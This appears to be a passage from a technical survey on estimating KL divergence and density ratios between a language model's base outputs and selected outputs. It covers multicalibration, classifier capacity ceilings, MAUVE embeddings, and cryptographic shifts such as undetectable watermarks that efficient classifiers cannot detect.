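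Many distributions can satisfy this requirement, and the maximum-entropy method picks the one closest to the base distribution in KL divergence. *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026) uses the same idea to adjust an estimated ratio so that chosen features balance between two samples. The paper calls the result a calibrated ratio, although the property is closer to multiaccuracy.

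Multiaccuracy leaves open how the weights are arranged inside each set. Gopalan and colleagues ask for more, in what they call sandwiching bounds. For every set C in the collection,

Q(C)/P(C) ≤ average of ŵ over selected answers in C ≤ average of w over selected answers in C.

The lower bound ensures that the weights reflect a real increase. If selection made a set ten times as common, its selected members should have an average weight of at least 10. The upper bound prevents the weights from indicating an increase that did not occur. When C contains every output, the upper bound requires that the plug-in chi-squared estimate not exceed the true divergence, and the overconfident classifier violated this requirement.

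Maximum-entropy weights can violate either bound. The table adapts one of the paper's examples. In it, a base model writes four kinds of answer equally often, and the collection contains only the sets defined by a single property (long, short, with sources, without sources).

| Kind of answer | P | Q | True ratio | Maximum-entropy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no sources | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
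| Long, no sources | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| Short, with sources | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| Long, with sources | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1.56 |

Under Q, 5/8 of answers are long and 5/8 have sources. The maximum-entropy method matches both figures and treats the two properties as independent. It gives the highest weights to long answers with sources, although selection left these exactly as common as before. It fails to pick out the two kinds that became more common, which are long answers without sources and short answers with sources. Selection made long answers 1.25 times as common, but the average weight of the selected long answers is only 1.19.

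That gap is small, but it multiplies across independent pairs of such properties. If answers had 14 of these pairs, the corresponding average would be less than half of what the lower bound requires. Another example in the paper violates the upper bound, with an average weight of 35/32 where the true average is 34/32.

### Multicalibrated partitions

To satisfy both bounds, Gopalan and colleagues divide the outputs into cells and give every output in a cell S the weight Q(S)/P(S). The partition is multicalibrated if, within each cell, every set in the collection has nearly the same share under P as under Q. The weight is then right for the whole cell and approximately right for the part of each set inside it.

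The algorithm starts with one cell that contains everything. Within each cell, it trains a simple classifier to tell base from selected answers. If the classifier finds a set that contains noticeably different shares of the two, the algorithm splits the cell along that set. When there are too many cells, it merges those with similar weights. In the example above, it would first separate long answers from short ones and then split each group by sources, which gives the correct weights of 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 1. The process has to end because each split raises the KL divergence from P to Q̂, merging lowers it by less than the splits raised it, and it can't exceed the true divergence.

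With real data, the shares match only up to some tolerance α, which loosens the sandwiching bounds. They loosen more when the chi-squared divergence is larger and less when the set contains a larger share of the selected answers. For best-of-16 and a set containing half of the selected answers, with a tolerance of one percentage point, the average weight can be up to 0.33 below the lower bound or up to 0.5 above the upper bound.

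The version that works with limited samples also exempts two cells, one rare under P and one rare under Q. The first exemption matters for selection because answers that are rare in the base distribution but common after selection have the largest ratios.

### Dividing the KL divergence among subgroups

An auditor may want to know which kinds of answer account for a divergence. For any set C, the KL divergence splits exactly into a term for the change in how common C is, plus the divergence inside C and the divergence outside it, each weighted by its share of selected answers. In the 2022 follow-up, Gopalan and colleagues ask when an estimated ratio gives a trustworthy figure for the part inside C. Besides multiaccuracy, they require that, within C,

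KL(Q||Q̂) + KL(Q̂||P) = KL(Q||P).

This is called the Pythagorean property. It places Q̂ between P and Q, so inside C the divergence from P to Q̂ can't exceed the divergence from P to Q. It also means that averaging the log ratio over Q gives the same estimate as averaging it over Q̂. Multicalibrated partitions have this property approximately.

Maximum-entropy weights need not have this property. Suppose selection removes long answers without sources, doubles the number of long answers with them, and leaves short answers untouched. Sources now appear in three quarters of answers overall, and the method assigns the same share to short answers, although their true share is still one half. The true divergence for short answers is zero, but one estimator gives 0.13 nats and the other gives −0.14. Gopalan and colleagues show that the same failure affects the log-linear form of KLIEP and one of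 Nguyen and colleagues' estimators, because both are essentially the same method as maximum entropy.

They tested this on mixtures of well-separated normal distributions in two dimensions. Each cluster in P had a slightly shifted counterpart in Q, and the true KL divergence between P and Q was 6.25 nats. The table gives the estimates from 30,000 samples, converted from bits to nats.

| Clusters | Multicalibration, random forest | Log-linear KLIEP, random forest | Multicalibration, single thresholds | Log-linear KLIEP, single thresholds |
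|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.57 | 4.46 | 4.42 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 4.18 | 2.52 | 4.19 | 0.47 |
| 15 | 4.10 | 1.55 | 3.49 | 0.25 |

Every estimate is too low, but multicalibration underestimates by much less as the number of clusters grows. Its estimates also vary less across clusters. With 15 clusters and random forests, their standard deviation was 0.42 nats, against 1.76 for log-linear KLIEP. But in five dimensions with 500,000 samples and random forests, log-linear KLIEP came slightly closer to the truth for 5 and 10 clusters, and multicalibration was clearly better only for 15.

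A second test used images of handwritten digits. In P, 90% of the digits were even, and in Q, 90% were odd, which makes the KL divergence about 1.76 nats. With random forests, multicalibration estimated 1.36 nats and log-linear KLIEP 1.34. With single thresholds, the estimates were 1.19 and 0.82. Both methods did reasonably well on subgroups made of one odd and one even digit, although every method did poorly on 4 and 8. The choice of method seems to matter most when the underlying classifiers are weak or the population has many distinct parts.

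### When ordinary training is enough

Most people train a neural network on log loss without building a partition. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that minimizing loss can be enough to achieve multicalibration. Their groups are all those that a network of k nodes can pick out from the input and the classifier's output. For all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, any n-node network whose squared loss is within ε of the best possible at that size is multicalibrated for those groups, up to an error of √(α + ε). The result extends to other proper losses, including log loss.

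To prove this, suppose the classifier's errors, multiplied by the function that picks out some group, average γ. Adding a small correction for that group lowers the squared loss by at least γ², and a network with k + 2 more nodes can include the correction. So if the best classifier of a given size still has a large error of this kind, slightly larger networks must have a noticeably lower loss. The loss starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so this can happen at only a limited number of sizes. Adding a small penalty for size to the loss avoids these sizes.

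This suggests a practical test, though the theorem strictly requires near-optimal training. If a somewhat larger classifier barely lowers the held-out loss, the smaller one is probably close to multicalibrated for simple groups. We can't conclude this if the loss is still falling as the classifier gets larger.

The theorem doesn't cover every kind of classifier. The best logistic regression may not even be calibrated, although it is multiaccurate for the features it uses. The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent finds a near-optimal network, or how much data training needs. Błasiok and colleagues cite experiments in which large networks were often calibrated without special effort, but in 2023 they knew of no experiments that measured multicalibration in large networks trained on massive datasets.

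The error of √(α + ε) is an average over the whole pool, so it can be ten times as large within a group that makes up a tenth of the pool. Keeping the error in such groups below one percentage point requires α to be at most one in a million. For groups that a 100-node network can pick out, the theorem then allows up to 102 million bad sizes. Even an error of one percentage point can greatly change the ratio when the probability is close to 100%. If the classifier gives a group a probability of 99%, the correct probability could be anywhere from 98% to 100%, and the correct ratio could be anywhere from 49 upwards.

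## Classifier capacity as a ceiling on measured divergence

Even the best classifier of its kind, trained on unlimited data, can underestimate the divergence. The true log ratio may depend on something missing from the classifier's input or be too complicated for the classifier to represent.

The variational bound assigns a value to every test function T, but a classifier with a fixed design and fixed inputs can produce only some of these functions. Call that set H. The capacity ceiling is the highest value that the bound reaches within it:

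ceiling = the largest value of E_Q[T] − E_P[f*(T)] over all T in H.

*The Inductive Bias of Restricted f-GANs* (Liu and Chaudhuri, 2018) calls this quantity a restricted f-divergence. It reaches the true divergence if H contains f′(w). For the Donsker–Varadhan form of KL, the ceiling is KL(Q||P) minus the smallest KL(Q||Q̂) that any classifier in the set can achieve. The ceiling therefore depends on P and Q as well as on the classifier, so one network may capture almost all of the divergence for one kind of selection and none of it for another.

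*Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (Sreekumar and Goldfeld, 2021) splits a neural estimator's error into approximation error, the gap between the true divergence and the ceiling, and empirical estimation error, the gap between the ceiling and the estimate from n samples. For a network with one hidden layer of k neurons, the paper proves that the total error in KL shrinks in proportion to 1/√k + 1/√n. More samples reduce only the second term. The proof requires ln w to be sufficiently smooth, so the result does not cover a filter, for which ln w drops to minus infinity at the edge of what the filter accepts.

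Optimisation adds a further error, because training may stop at a classifier much worse than the best one in H. Training longer or restarting may fix that, but H still limits how much divergence can be measured.

### One threshold on the score

Suppose a classifier for best-of-n learns only whether an answer's score beats the base median. Half of the base answers do, so the estimated density ratio can't exceed 2 and the KL estimate can't exceed 1 bit (0.693 nats). At n = 16 the estimate is at most 0.9997 bits, while the true divergence is 2.65 bits. At n = 60,000 the true divergence is 14.4 bits, but the estimate still can't exceed 1 bit.

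Moving the threshold helps a great deal. If it lies at quantile t, a fraction 1 − t of base answers and 1 − tⁿ of winners score above it, so the ceiling is

(1 − tⁿ)·ln[(1 − tⁿ)/(1 − t)] + (n − 1)·tⁿ·ln t.

The table gives this ceiling in nats for the median and for the best choice of t.

| n | True KL | Median threshold | Best threshold | Position of the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 40th percentile |
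| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 1.50 | 85th percentile |
| 256 | 4.55 | 0.69 | 4.04 | 98.7th percentile |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.69 | 9.35 | 99.993rd percentile |

Both classifiers receive one binary feature of the score, but at n = 60,000 their ceilings differ by a factor of more than 13. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to the ceiling. The ceiling depends on whether the classifier can identify the answers that selection favours, and a threshold that suits weak selection is too low for strong selection.

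### Clipped logits, truncated inputs and frozen embeddings

Developers sometimes clip a classifier's logits to keep training stable. If the logits must lie between −B and B, the plug-in estimate can't exceed B, the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan bound can't exceed B + 1, and the Donsker–Varadhan bound can't exceed 2B. For example, best-of-60,000 sampling has a KL of 10.0 nats. With B = 5, an otherwise perfect classifier trained on log loss would give 5.0 nats for the plug-in estimate, 6.0 for Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan and 8.7 for Donsker–Varadhan. The Donsker–Varadhan bound is closest to the true KL because it depends only on differences between logits, so very low logits on base answers partly make up for the cap on selected ones. The clipped function that maximizes this bound would give 9.1 nats.

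A limit on input length has a similar effect. *ACTG-ARL* (2025), a paper on private synthetic text, lists five embedding models from earlier work that cut off their input after 75 to 256 tokens. In the earlier example, further training moved a 500-token answer by 50 nats, or 0.1 nats per token. The first 75 tokens account for 7.5 of those nats and the first 256 for 25.6. A classifier with truncated input can miss the entire divergence if a filter checks only the last line of a long calculation and the opening doesn't help predict whether that line is right.

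An embedding can lose important information even when the model reads the whole text. MAUVE, a widely used score of how closely one collection of text resembles another, is computed from embeddings, and its best value is 1. *SOL* (2026) replaced random tokens near the beginning of texts and found that the MAUVE score did not reflect the damage when the embedding came from the last hidden state of a left-to-right language model. Averaging the hidden states over the text fixed this, but the score then plateaued at low levels of corruption.

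Auditors often freeze the embedding model and train only a logistic regression on top. Liu and Chaudhuri's results give the exact ceiling for this design. If the weights can take any value, the ceiling is the smallest divergence from P among all distributions whose average features match those of Q. This design therefore can't detect a change that leaves the average of every feature the same.

For example, suppose a filter keeps only answers between the 25th and 75th percentiles of length. The KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the only feature is an answer's percentile rank by length, its average stays at one half, so the ceiling is zero. Adding the square of the rank as a second feature raises the ceiling to about 0.52 nats. For best-of-16, the score's quantile u alone gives a ceiling of 1.833 nats, close to the KL divergence of 1.835.

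Limits on the weights lower the ceiling further. If the weight vector can't be longer than R, Liu and Chaudhuri's formula implies that the ceiling is at most R times the distance between the average embeddings of P and Q. With R = 5 and average embeddings 0.2 apart, the estimate can't exceed 1 nat, however much data is used. A strong penalty on large weights, added to prevent overfitting, can have the same effect.

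### Which features matter for text

Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, compared several ways of estimating a divergence between human and machine text. To compute MAUVE, they mix the two distributions in varying proportions, measure the KL divergence from each distribution to each mixture, and take the area under the resulting curve. Their default method groups text embeddings into 500 clusters and compares how often each kind of text falls into each cluster. Their classifier method trains a logistic regression on frozen embeddings. They avoided a more flexible classifier because earlier work on images had found that networks trained on raw pixels picked up artefacts, separated the two samples perfectly and gave poor density ratio estimates.

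The tests used web text generated by GPT-2 models of four sizes. The classifier's scores had a rank correlation of 0.979 with the default method's scores. Both methods had a correlation of 0.857 with human ratings of how human-like the text was, which is a worst-case figure that allows for random variation in the scores. But the raters and the default method both placed plain sampling from the small model above plain sampling from the medium one, and the classifier did not. The classifier also gave tied scores to two sampling settings that the default method could rank.

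The choice of features made a larger difference.

| Method or features | Correlation with default MAUVE | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters, GPT-2 embeddings (default) | 1.00 | 0.857 |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 0.979 | 0.857 |
| GloVe word embeddings | 0.993 | 0.928 |
| Shared three-token sequences | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| Shared five-token subsequences, gaps allowed | 0.783 | 0.286 |
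| Model probabilities, no embedding | 0.430 | 0.371 |

The method in the last row used the largest GPT-2 model to approximate the unknown probabilities of human text, and it may have failed because the approximation was poor. The methods in the two rows before it used only 800 and 200 samples, fewer than the default, to shorten the computation. Still, Pillutla and colleagues conclude that a good embedding matters more than which embedding-based estimator is used.

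GloVe gives each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context, and the study averages these lists over a text. Shuffling the words in every text therefore leaves the GloVe score unchanged but changes the score with GPT-2 embeddings. The GloVe scores still agreed with the human ratings better than the GPT-2 scores did. The systems under comparison evidently differed in vocabulary as well as word order, so a method that ignores word order could still rank them. It would measure no divergence if selection only rearranged words.

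Rank correlations also can't reveal a ceiling that lowers every estimate. If every estimate were exactly a third of the true divergence, the ranking would still be perfect. The human comparison covered only eight combinations of model and sampling method, and the raters judged quality rather than divergence. Pillutla and colleagues recommend MAUVE for comparing models and warn that the absolute scores mean less. Embedding the outputs, like applying any other function to them, can't raise an f-divergence, and they prove that it leaves the divergence unchanged if no two texts share an embedding. Even then, a logistic regression may be unable to extract the information in the embedding.

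*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern when it trained classifiers to identify which language model had written a text. With special characters removed, fine-tuned embedding models reached 95.1% accuracy on commercial chat models. Shuffling the words of each text lowered accuracy only to 88.9%, but shuffling the letters brought it close to chance. A linear classifier on word and phrase frequencies reached 85.5%. Word choice is evidently enough to tell these models apart, but that doesn't mean it is enough to measure the effect of a filter that checks whether an argument is valid.

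A weak embedding can also make a system look better than it is. ACTG-ARL scored the same synthetic dataset with several embedding models, and the weaker ones gave higher MAUVE scores than a stronger one, Qwen3-Embedding-4B. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, advises using an embedding that captures the features the data's eventual use depends on. It adds that the eventual model's embedding is rarely available when people generate the data, so they use general-purpose encoders instead.

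### What a network of limited size can miss

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, prove that a classifier's limited size alone can keep it from detecting an enormous difference between two distributions. Suppose m answers are drawn from the base distribution P, and the selected distribution Q picks uniformly at random from those m. If m is about p/ε², times a constant and a logarithmic factor, then almost certainly no network with p parameters has an average output (suitably bounded) that differs by more than ε between P and Q.

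The proof starts with one fixed network. Its average output over m random answers from P is close to its average under P, and the chance of an error above ε falls exponentially with m·ε². There are infinitely many networks with p parameters, but small changes to the parameters barely alter the output, so a finite list approximates all of them, with a length that grows exponentially with p. Once m·ε² is sufficiently larger than p, the chance that any network on the list has a large error is tiny, so a single collection of m stored answers is nearly indistinguishable from P to every network with p parameters.

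Suppose a typical base answer has probability e^−100 and a service replaces the model with a bank of one million stored answers. The KL divergence from P to Q is about 100 − ln(1,000,000), or 86 nats. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, the theorem requires one million answers for p = 10,000 and ε = 0.1. Arora and colleagues point out that the proof would still work if the discriminator saw many more samples from P, because the limit comes from the discriminator's capacity.

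An auditor could catch this particular trick without a classifier by checking a sample for repeated answers. The classifier misses repeats because it judges one answer at a time. A sample of 2,000 answers from the bank contains about two million pairs, of which about two should be identical, while repeats from the original model would be practically impossible. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019) report in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* that later work by Arora and others used a test based on this "birthday paradox" to show that real GANs lack diversity.

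The theorem shows that such a Q exists, but ordinary selection doesn't necessarily produce one. For example, selecting with a reward model that scores polite answers higher changes the average of a fairly simple function, which a small network may well be able to represent. Still, because such a Q exists, a near-chance result from a p-parameter network can't give a useful upper bound on the KL divergence unless the auditor knows more about Q.

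### Stronger discriminators, and discriminators built for the job

Making the discriminator as large as possible doesn't solve the problem. Arora and colleagues also show that with an unrestricted discriminator, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a high-dimensional normal distribution and a finite sample from it is ln 2, the maximum value, because the discriminator can memorise the sample. Evaluating on fresh data would expose the memorisation, but would leave the auditor with a classifier that had learned little and a loose lower bound on the divergence.

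*On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) explains that a larger set of discriminators never gives a smaller distance between the true distributions, but needs more samples before the measured distance can be trusted. The paper calls a set discriminative if its distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Even networks with a single neuron meet this condition if the neuron can use any weights and its activation function isn't a polynomial. Sums of such neurons can approximate any continuous function, so if every neuron has the same average under P and Q, every continuous function does too.

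Single neurons also need few samples. For one common type of neuron, the sampling term in Zhang and colleagues' bound is about 0.04 with 100,000 samples and 95% confidence, whatever the number of dimensions. But a small single-neuron distance guarantees very little in high dimensions. Zhang and colleagues compare it with a stronger distance, the largest difference in averages over all functions with limited height and slope. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the stronger distance is at most the single-neuron distance raised to the power 2/(d + 3), where d is the number of dimensions. If the single-neuron distance is 0.001, the upper bound on the stronger distance is 0.03 in one dimension and 0.99 in a thousand.

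KL is harder still to control. Zhang and colleagues start from the identity

KL(Q||P) + KL(P||Q) = E_Q[ln w] − E_P[ln w].

Suppose ln w is a constant plus a weighted sum of functions in the discriminator set, and the absolute values of the weights add up to Λ. The sum of the two KL divergences is then at most Λ times the largest difference in averages that any discriminator finds. For best-of-16, ln w is 2.77 + 15 ln u, so Λ = 15 if ln u is one of the functions. The average of ln u is −1/16 among winners and −1 among base answers, a difference of 15/16. Multiplying by 15 gives 14.1 nats, which is exactly the sum of the two divergences. A classifier on its own can't provide an upper bound like this, because the bound requires knowing the form of ln w and a limit on its weights.

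Bai and colleagues argue that we often know something about the form, so a discriminator only has to detect differences that can arise within a given family of distributions. They call this ability restricted approximability. For normal distributions with limited means and well-behaved covariances, single-neuron discriminators are enough, and they give a distance within a factor proportional to √d of the Wasserstein distance (the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other). For an exponential family, whose log densities are weighted sums of fixed features plus a constant, linear functions of those features are enough.

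Bai and colleagues' main example is a generator built from an invertible neural network with ℓ layers. A network with at most ℓ + 2 layers can represent the log ratio of any two distributions in this family, so capacity does not limit the measured divergence. The number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the dimension. In experiments with synthetic data, ordinary discriminators also gave distances that closely followed the Wasserstein distance or KL divergence. They conjecture that the lack of diversity in real GANs may come from poor optimisation instead of weak discriminators. But their experiments included simple two-dimensional curves and invertible generators, which are much easier to handle than text.

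The reply also applies to some kinds of selection. A language model computes the log probability of any text it can write, so a classifier containing copies of the base model and the further-trained model could represent ln w exactly. An auditor without the models' weights would still have to find the right parameters by training. If the selection was best-of-n with a known scorer, a logistic regression on ln u is enough for every n. Neither design would necessarily help with an undisclosed filter or a team of editors, because nobody can say which family of distributions they produce. Bai and colleagues accept that some restriction is unavoidable, since an arbitrary network could probably generate output that no efficient test can distinguish from random.

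### Looking for a ceiling

The usual check is to train increasingly capable classifiers and see when the estimate stops growing. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) similarly notes that a richer set of classifiers may contain one that separates two distributions better, which lowers the error rate a test could achieve. Suppose, for example, that the selection is best-of-16 and the classifier receives only which of several equal-sized groups of base answers the score falls into.

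| Number of groups | Ceiling (nats) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.73 |
| 20 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 1.83 |

The ceiling approaches the true 1.835 nats, and the shrinking gains suggest that little divergence remains undetected. With real classifiers, the auditor should also vary the amount of training data. If the largest classifier improves when it gets twice as much data, the plateau came at least partly from a shortage of samples. The series should also include a different embedding, the full text, and a network with trainable embedding layers, because classifiers trained on the same frozen embedding all miss the differences it fails to capture, whatever their size.

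A second check is to test the same classifier on selections whose strength is known. The auditor selects base answers by a chosen rule and compares the classifier's estimate with the true divergence. Keeping the longest tenth of answers gives a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and best-of-16 with a scorer that rarely gives ties gives 1.835 nats. If the classifier estimates 2.2 nats for the length filter but only 0.3 for an equally strict filter on factual accuracy, it detects differences in factual accuracy very poorly, though more data or better training might still fix this.

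*GEMCo* (2026), which compares synthetic counselling conversations with real ones, includes a test of this sort. It splits the real messages at their median length and computes MAUVE between the short and long halves. The score is 0.060, close to the minimum of zero, so the embedding clearly responds to length. Matching the real messages to the synthetic ones by length still gives a score of only 0.196, which suggests that they differ in more than length.

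GEMCo also compares two random halves of the real conversations, which have a true divergence of zero. This comparison is necessary because two samples from the same distribution need not score 1, as *How to DP-fy Your Data* notes. The samples must also be the same size as those in the main comparison, because sample size can affect the score. SOL found that MAUVE, with the usual one cluster for every ten samples, was still changing at 5,000 samples.

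Passing these tests is reassuring only for selections that resemble the ones tested. Suppose a vendor uses best-of-16 and then discards half of the winners according to whether the last paragraph cites a source. If citations are unrelated to everything else in the answer, the true divergence is 1.835 + 0.693 = 2.53 nats. A series of classifiers that never receive the last paragraph would level off at 1.835 nats. They would also pass a known-selection test based on the reward model, and their plateau would match the formula for best-of-16, so the auditor might not look for further selection.

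Giving the classifiers the whole input doesn't remove the problem either, because the estimate can stay flat as capacity grows and then jump. For example, a filter might keep only answers that have an even number of k yes-or-no properties, where each property occurs independently in half of the base answers. Any k − 1 of the properties then have the same joint distribution before and after selection. The ceiling therefore stays at zero as the number of properties a classifier can combine rises from one to k − 1, and only a classifier that can combine all k can reach the true value of 0.693 nats. Cryptographic constructions can prevent any efficient classifier from reaching the jump.

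## Shifts that no efficient classifier can detect

Cryptography supplies pairs of distributions that are far apart, yet no classifier that anyone could train in practice can tell them apart.

A test is a function that reads one answer and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between its chance of outputting 1 on a selected answer and on a base answer. Total variation distance is the largest advantage of any test. Computational indistinguishability is defined using only tests that need little computation. Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan (2024), in *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration*, call two distributions δ-indistinguishable for circuits of size s if no test built from s logic gates has an advantage above δ. Cryptographers often use a version with a security parameter, such as the length of a key, and require the advantage of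 every polynomial-time test to shrink faster than one over any polynomial in that parameter.

More samples help such tests very little. If we replace k selected answers with base answers one at a time, each replacement changes the test's behaviour by at most δ, so the total advantage is at most kδ. If δ is 2^−40, a million samples give an advantage of less than one in a million.

### A short seed and a long string

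A pseudorandom generator is an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from random bits. Gopalan and colleagues use one to show why estimating accurate ratios for individual outputs is infeasible. Let P be the distribution of 1,024 fair coin flips, and let Q be the distribution of the generator's 1,024-bit output when its seed is 128 random bits.

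P gives every string a probability of 2^−1024, so the KL divergence in bits is 1,024 minus the entropy of Q. That entropy can't exceed 128 bits, because the seed is the only source of randomness. The KL divergence is therefore at least 896 bits, or 621 nats. If no two seeds give the same string, every string in Q has a density ratio of 2^896. A classifier with unlimited computing power could tell P from Q using one string, by trying every seed. At a trillion seeds a second, the search would take about ten billion billion years.

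An efficient classifier detects almost none of this divergence. Suppose its log ratios, ln ŵ, always lie between −B and B. If their average under Q exceeded their average under P by more than 2Bδ, some threshold on ln ŵ would give a test with an advantage above δ, which no efficient test has. The Donsker–Varadhan value is the average under Q minus ln Z, and ln Z is at least the average of ln ŵ under P, so the value is at most 2Bδ. For B = 100 and δ = 2^−40, that is less than 2 × 10^−10 nats.

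Better training can't help, because the whole audit, from collecting samples to fitting a classifier and outputting a number, is also an efficient algorithm. If that number were reliably higher for Q against P than for P against P, the audit would break the generator. The usual checks wouldn't reveal the shift either. A classifier that always outputs 50% has a normaliser of exactly 1 and is almost perfectly calibrated within every sizeable group that an efficient test can pick out, and larger networks do no better.

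Samples therefore aren't enough to tell whether every string is ordinary or has an extremely large ratio. Gopalan and colleagues add that the example extends from uniform bits to other distributions with enough entropy.

The argument assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can invert on typical outputs. This is a standard assumption in cryptography, and it implies that P ≠ NP. The 128-bit example needs the more specific assumption that its particular generator resists every feasible attack at that seed length. A given generator can be weak even if one-way functions exist.

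### Undetectable watermarks

For language models, the closest counterpart is a kind of watermark. A watermark is a hidden signal in generated text that lets someone recognise the text later. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have begun to use watermarking. Many schemes favour certain words, which changes the output distribution in ways that a classifier could detect.

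In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) sought a watermark that only the holder of a secret key can detect. Under their definition, a tester can query the original model and a second model that may or may not carry the watermark, using any prompts and choosing each one after seeing the earlier replies. The watermark is undetectable if no polynomial-time tester without the key can tell whether the second model carries it noticeably better than by guessing.

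Their simplest scheme filters the model's answers using a keyed pseudorandom function, which assigns each text b bits that look random to anyone without the key. The model redraws its answer until all b bits are zero. For a fixed key, about one answer in 2^b passes the filter, so the KL divergence is about b bits. With b = 10, the divergence is about 6.9 nats, and each answer takes about 1,024 draws. Someone with the key can check the bits, and will wrongly flag about one unmarked text in 1,024.

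Without the key, the filter is undetectable as long as no text appears twice, because the bits attached to each new text behave like fresh coin flips, independent of its content. Discarding answers by coin flip doesn't change the distribution of the remaining answers.

To make repeats unlikely, Christ and colleagues first assume that no response has a probability above 2^−5λ, where λ is the security parameter. Even 2^λ queries then lead to at most about 2^(2λ) draws, while a repeat becomes likely only at around 2^(2.5λ) draws. To drop this assumption, they mark only responses whose own probability is below 2^−6λ.

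Their main scheme, which doesn't need redrawing, treats text as a string of bits. The model gives each next bit a probability p of being 1. The scheme computes a pseudorandom number u between 0 and 1 and writes a 1 if u is at most p. To someone without the key, u looks uniform, so the bit has the right distribution. The scheme writes the opening of each response with true randomness, until the opening is unlikely ever to recur. It then computes each later u by applying the pseudorandom function to the key, that opening and the bit's position.

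So the key and the opening determine the rest of the response. Suppose responses carry 1,000 bits of entropy on average, with about 128 of those bits in the opening. The KL divergence from the original model is about 870 bits for a typical fixed key, close to the figure for the generator.

This large shift is easy to detect with the key. The detector recomputes each u and scores the bit as −ln u if it is 1 and −ln(1 − u) if it is 0. Unmarked text averages 1 per bit, while marked text averages 1.69 where the model was choosing evenly between 0 and 1. Over 1,000 such bits, the total averages about 1,693 instead of 1,000, a gap of nearly 22 standard deviations.

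### Best-of-n with a keyed scorer

Best-of-n can also produce a shift that no efficient classifier can detect. Suppose the score is a keyed pseudorandom function of the text, with values between 0 and 1 that are unrelated to the text's meaning. The ratio formula for best-of-n holds for any scorer, so with a fixed key the KL divergence of best-of-16 is still 1.835 nats. But to anyone without the key, choosing the answer with the highest of sixteen such scores looks like choosing one of the sixteen at random, which is the same as drawing from P. A classifier that found most of the 1.835 nats with a reward model as the scorer would find about zero here.

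This requires that candidates rarely repeat, since a text gets the same score every time it appears. If a prompt has only two equally likely answers, as in Beirami and colleagues' counterexample, best-of-16 almost always returns the one that scores higher under the key. Ten identical replies in a row would already look suspicious, because their probability under P is only 1 in 512.

Long answers easily meet the condition. If no answer has a probability above p, the chance of any repeat among m draws is at most m²p/2. An auditor who collects a million winners for one prompt triggers 16 million draws, so if p = e^−100, the chance of a repeat is at most about 5 × 10^−30. Unless a repeat occurs or someone breaks the pseudorandom function, the million winners look exactly like a million base answers.

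| Source of the shift | True KL (bits) | Estimate without the key or seed | Does a small classifier that detects it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, 128-bit seed, 1,024-bit output | at least 896 | about 0 | No |
| Redrawing until ten keyed bits are zero | about 10 | about 0 | Yes, with the key inside |
| Best-of-16 with a keyed scorer | 2.65 | about 0 | Yes, with the key inside |
| Bit-by-bit watermark, 1,000 bits of entropy | about 870 | about 0 | Yes, with the key inside |

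For keyed best-of-16, a program that contains the key can compute the score and reach 89% balanced accuracy, as with any other scorer. A moderately large network could do the same computation, so its capacity ceiling is close to the full divergence. But training can't find the right weights, because doing so would break the pseudorandom function. The generator, by contrast, has no fixed secret that would help a classifier recognise all its strings, because each string has a fresh seed.

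An auditor who can count draws can still bound the shift from best-of-n, because the upper limit of ln n holds with or without the key. Counting doesn't help with the bit-by-bit watermark, which draws each response only once.

### Stand-in distributions

Several recent theorems describe how well small tests can distinguish two distributions. For any P and Q, there are stand-in distributions P̃ and Q̃ such that small tests can't tell P̃ from P or Q̃ from Q. The total variation distance between P̃ and Q̃ approximately matches the advantage that small tests can achieve in distinguishing P from Q.

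The construction starts with a balanced pool of base and selected answers. It replaces the ideal classifier's output, g, with an efficient classifier h that is calibrated and whose errors, h − g, have almost no correlation with any small test. An answer drawn from the pool then gets a new label, "selected" with probability h and "base" otherwise. Q̃ is the distribution of answers labelled selected, and P̃ is the distribution of those labelled base. The ratio Q̃/P̃ equals the classifier's odds, h/(1 − h).

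Small tests can't distinguish Q̃ from Q because they can't detect the errors in h. The best possible test between the stand-ins compares h with 1 − h, so it is easy to compute. Calibration ensures that this test does about as well on the real distributions. In the generator example, h can be one half everywhere, so both stand-ins are the even mixture of P and Q, and the distance between them is zero.

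The existence of a suitable h goes back to a regularity lemma from 2009. As Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, explain, the lemma gives any function, however complex, a simple substitute that a chosen set of tests can't tell from the original. Marcussen and colleagues used the stronger property of multicalibration to build the stand-ins. For k answers and a tolerance ε, their theorem says that:

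- no circuit of size s has an advantage above the stand-ins' total variation distance plus 2kε;
- some circuit of size s′ has an advantage of at least that distance minus 2kε.

The second circuit has to be larger. Its size s′ is proportional to sk/ε⁶, plus a polynomial in k/ε.

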